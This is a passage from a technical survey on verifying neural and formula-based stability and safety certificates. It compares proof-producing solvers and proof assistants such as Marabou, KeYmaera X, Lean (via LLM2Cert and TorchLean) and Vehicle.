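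At least one of the unsat answers was wrong. Marabou found a counterexample for that query, and Picid's proof had holes in the parts of the search where the error could have occurred. A user who saw only "unsat" would have accepted a certificate that fails.

Isac and colleagues report that more than 99.9% of the proofs across all their benchmarks were valid, but their table gives about 99.2%. The share was much lower for the safety certificates, where three of the nine single-core proofs were incomplete or invalid. Picid also handles only ReLU networks, so if the dynamics are curved, its proofs, like mixed-integer checks, cover only a piecewise linear model of them.

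The contest organizers describe requiring proofs for unsat answers as a longer-term goal. If this became a rule, the winner, α,β-CROWN, would have to supply a proof to score points for an unsat answer.

### Polynomials and differential dynamic logic

Exact solvers for polynomials avoid rounding, but their answers can be hard to check. In cylindrical algebraic decomposition, checking one sample per cell is easy, but proving that the cells are correct requires the theory behind the projection step. Ábrahám and colleagues argued in 2021 that these methods give no simple proof of unsatisfiability, and that newer algorithms that build cells around sample points may make proofs easier to produce.

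A sum of squares is a much simpler witness. For example, anyone can check the formula −V̇ = 2(x − 2y)² + 8y² for the earlier two-variable linear system by multiplying it out. But optimization programs usually find such expressions in floating point, and rounded coefficients may not multiply out exactly. Cao and colleagues rechecked seven certificates from SynNLF, a tool based on sums of squares, against the exact conditions, and four failed. They also cite earlier work that checked exact sums of squares for Lyapunov functions in Minlog, a proof assistant. People write mathematical proofs in such a program, and a small core, the kernel, checks every step.

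These witnesses prove inequalities, not stability itself. Differential dynamic logic, the language of the KeYmaera X prover, can state both. Its basic formula, [α]P, means that P holds after every possible run of a process α, which may be a differential equation. For example,

x² ≤ 1/4 → [x′ = −x + x³] x² ≤ 1/4

means that a trajectory starting between −1/2 and 1/2 never leaves that interval. (Here x′ is the derivative of x.) A proof rule for barriers reduces the claim to arithmetic. Where x² = 1/4, the derivative of x² must be negative, and it equals −2x² + 2x⁴ = −3/8.

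Stability needs quantifiers as well. For every ε > 0 there must be a τ > 0 such that [x′ = f(x)] |x| < ε holds for every starting point with |x| < τ. Tan and Platzer proved in this logic that the Lyapunov conditions imply such statements, and applied the result to specific systems. KeYmaera X's kernel checks the reasoning about differential equations. For real arithmetic, KeYmaera X calls outside programs such as Mathematica or Z3, so the user still has to trust their answers.

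### Formulas checked by solvers and Lean

LLM2Cert, Cao and colleagues' system, combines solvers with Lean, whose kernel also checks the arithmetic. A language model writes each candidate, and a controller if necessary, as an explicit formula. The system splits the theorem's conditions into separate obligations, tests them on sampled states, and then sends each one to SMT solvers or to Lean. It accepts a solver's unsat answer as proof and passes obligations that end in delta-sat or a timeout to Lean.

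In Lean, the statement is fixed in advance and the language model may write only the proof. The system rejects any proof that contains placeholders or extra axioms. A reader still has to check that the statement describes the intended dynamical system, but doesn't have to read the proof.

The barrier condition with a cosine that dReal could not accept belongs to the system

dx₁/dt = x₂ + u₁, dx₂/dt = −0.3x₁ − 0.2(1 + cos x₁)x₂ − 0.1x₁³ + u₂.

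The system starts within 0.6 of the origin and must avoid the disc of radius 1 around (2, 2). Both inputs must stay between −1 and 1. The model generated the controller uᵢ = −xᵢ/(1 + xᵢ²) and, in the sign convention used here, the barrier B = x₁² + x₂² − 1.

Solvers proved that the inputs stay within their limits and that B has the right sign on the initial and unsafe sets. The remaining obligation was Ḃ < 0 on the unit circle, where B = 0. The Lean proof writes −Ḃ as

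2x₁²/(1 + x₁²) + 2x₂²/(1 + x₂²) + (0.2x₁² − 1.4)x₁x₂ + 0.4(1 + cos x₁)x₂².

On the circle, the first two terms add up to at least x₁² + x₂² = 1. The third is at least −0.7, because |x₁x₂| is at most 1/2, and the last is never negative. So Ḃ ≤ −0.3.

The missing bounds are easy to give dReal, because every state on the unit circle has coordinates between −1 and 1. With them, dReal would have to return unsat at its default tolerance, which is far smaller than the margin of 0.3. The example therefore shows that Lean can prove the result, but not that Lean was necessary.

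The test set contains 105 problems, and LLM2Cert verified 81. When the system could use only solvers it verified 57, and with only Lean it verified 60. Cao and colleagues then fixed the 81 successful certificates and compared the two methods on the same obligations, with 900 seconds for each:

| Method | Polynomial systems | Other systems | Mean time per verified certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT solvers only | 41 of 41 | 18 of 40 | 1.7 s and 8.3 s |
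| Lean only | 30 of 41 | 34 of 40 | 512 s and 638 s |
| Both | 41 of 41 | 40 of 40 | 2.5 s and 239 s |

The solvers left 22 certificates unresolved. Lean alone proved 21 of these, and the last one needed Lean and the solvers together. Extra time hardly helped the solvers: of the 59 certificates they verified, 58 needed no more than 30 seconds per obligation.

In the main run, 52 of the 81 certificates had no Lean proof of their conditions, so they depend entirely on the solvers' unsat answers. However, Cao and colleagues proved in Lean that the conditions imply stability or safety, assuming that trajectories exist and are unique. For the 64 certificates that Lean verified by itself, the same kernel has therefore checked both that the conditions hold and that they imply stability or safety. These certificates are short formulas, not trained networks.

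### Networks inside proof assistants

A user can reason about a network in a proof assistant without representing the network's internals, provided that the network satisfies a stated property. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) use this approach for neural controllers in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*. Their tool, Vehicle, sends the property to Marabou and also exports it to a proof assistant, where the user proves that any controller with this property keeps the system safe.

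In one example, a car has to stay on the road in a crosswind. The controller N reads the present and previous position measurements, x₀ and x₁, and must satisfy

|N(x₀, x₁) + 2x₀ − x₁| < 1.25

whenever both measurements are at most 3.25 in magnitude. Marabou can check this inequality because it involves only the network and linear terms. The user then proves by induction over time steps that the car never leaves the road, if the wind changes by at most 1 per step and each measurement is wrong by at most 0.25. Daggitt and colleagues completed this proof in four proof assistants.

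They also study a continuous-time system, a device that gives a patient an antibiotic. The network sets each dose based on the patient's drug concentration, temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. A proof of about 1,200 lines in the Rocq proof assistant shows that the concentration never exceeds the safe limit.

These proofs take the network's property as given, as an assumption in Isabelle (another proof assistant) and as an axiom in Imandra. If Marabou's answer is wrong, the system-level theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to the network. The exported specification at least guarantees that both proofs refer to the same property. In an earlier project using KeYmaera X, the researchers joined the two results by hand on paper.

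TorchLean (George and colleagues) defines the neural network in Lean as a computation graph with a precise mathematical meaning, and uses the same graph for training, differentiation and verification. An outside program such as α,β-CROWN can supply bounds, which a Lean program then recomputes or checks on this graph. TorchLean can interpret the graph over the real numbers, over intervals or in an exact model of 32-bit arithmetic, so one can specify which of these a theorem covers.

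Some results that Lean produces are not theorems checked by its kernel. For a set of image-classification problems, TorchLean recomputes the bounds in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which the kernel cannot verify. This is an independent re-check, but it relies on Lean's compiler and the processor. The outside program verified 13 of the 30 problems, and the Lean checker verified at most six.

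George and colleagues also apply TorchLean to a neural controller with a neural Lyapunov candidate. One refinement stage took about 0.015 seconds in Python but 1,212 seconds in Lean with exact 32-bit semantics, roughly 80,000 times as long. Alongside these timings, they report an upper bound of about 0.187 on the training loss over a small box. The loss measures violations of the Lyapunov conditions, so only a bound of zero would rule them out.

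### What is missing for a neural certificate

The strongest evidence here that a neural certificate satisfies its conditions is the set of CERSYVE proofs that Carcara accepted. These proofs show that a network satisfies the inequalities on a box of states, but they contain no theorem about trajectories. LLM2Cert has such theorems in Lean, but only for certificates written as formulas. Vehicle's theorems assume the network's property without proof.

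Joining the two would be easy for a tiny network. In the running example, the proof needs only one fact about the networks, that |tanh(x)| ≤ |x|, and the rest follows from the general Lyapunov theorem.

Proofs for larger networks are harder to re-check because of their size and the limits of the checkers. One checker for Marabou's proofs, written in Imandra, has a formal proof of correctness, but Isac and colleagues note that it lacks support for basic optimizations and so works only for small networks. Daggitt and colleagues propose connecting Vehicle to this checker, so that Imandra could derive the network's property from Marabou's proof instead of accepting the property as an axiom.
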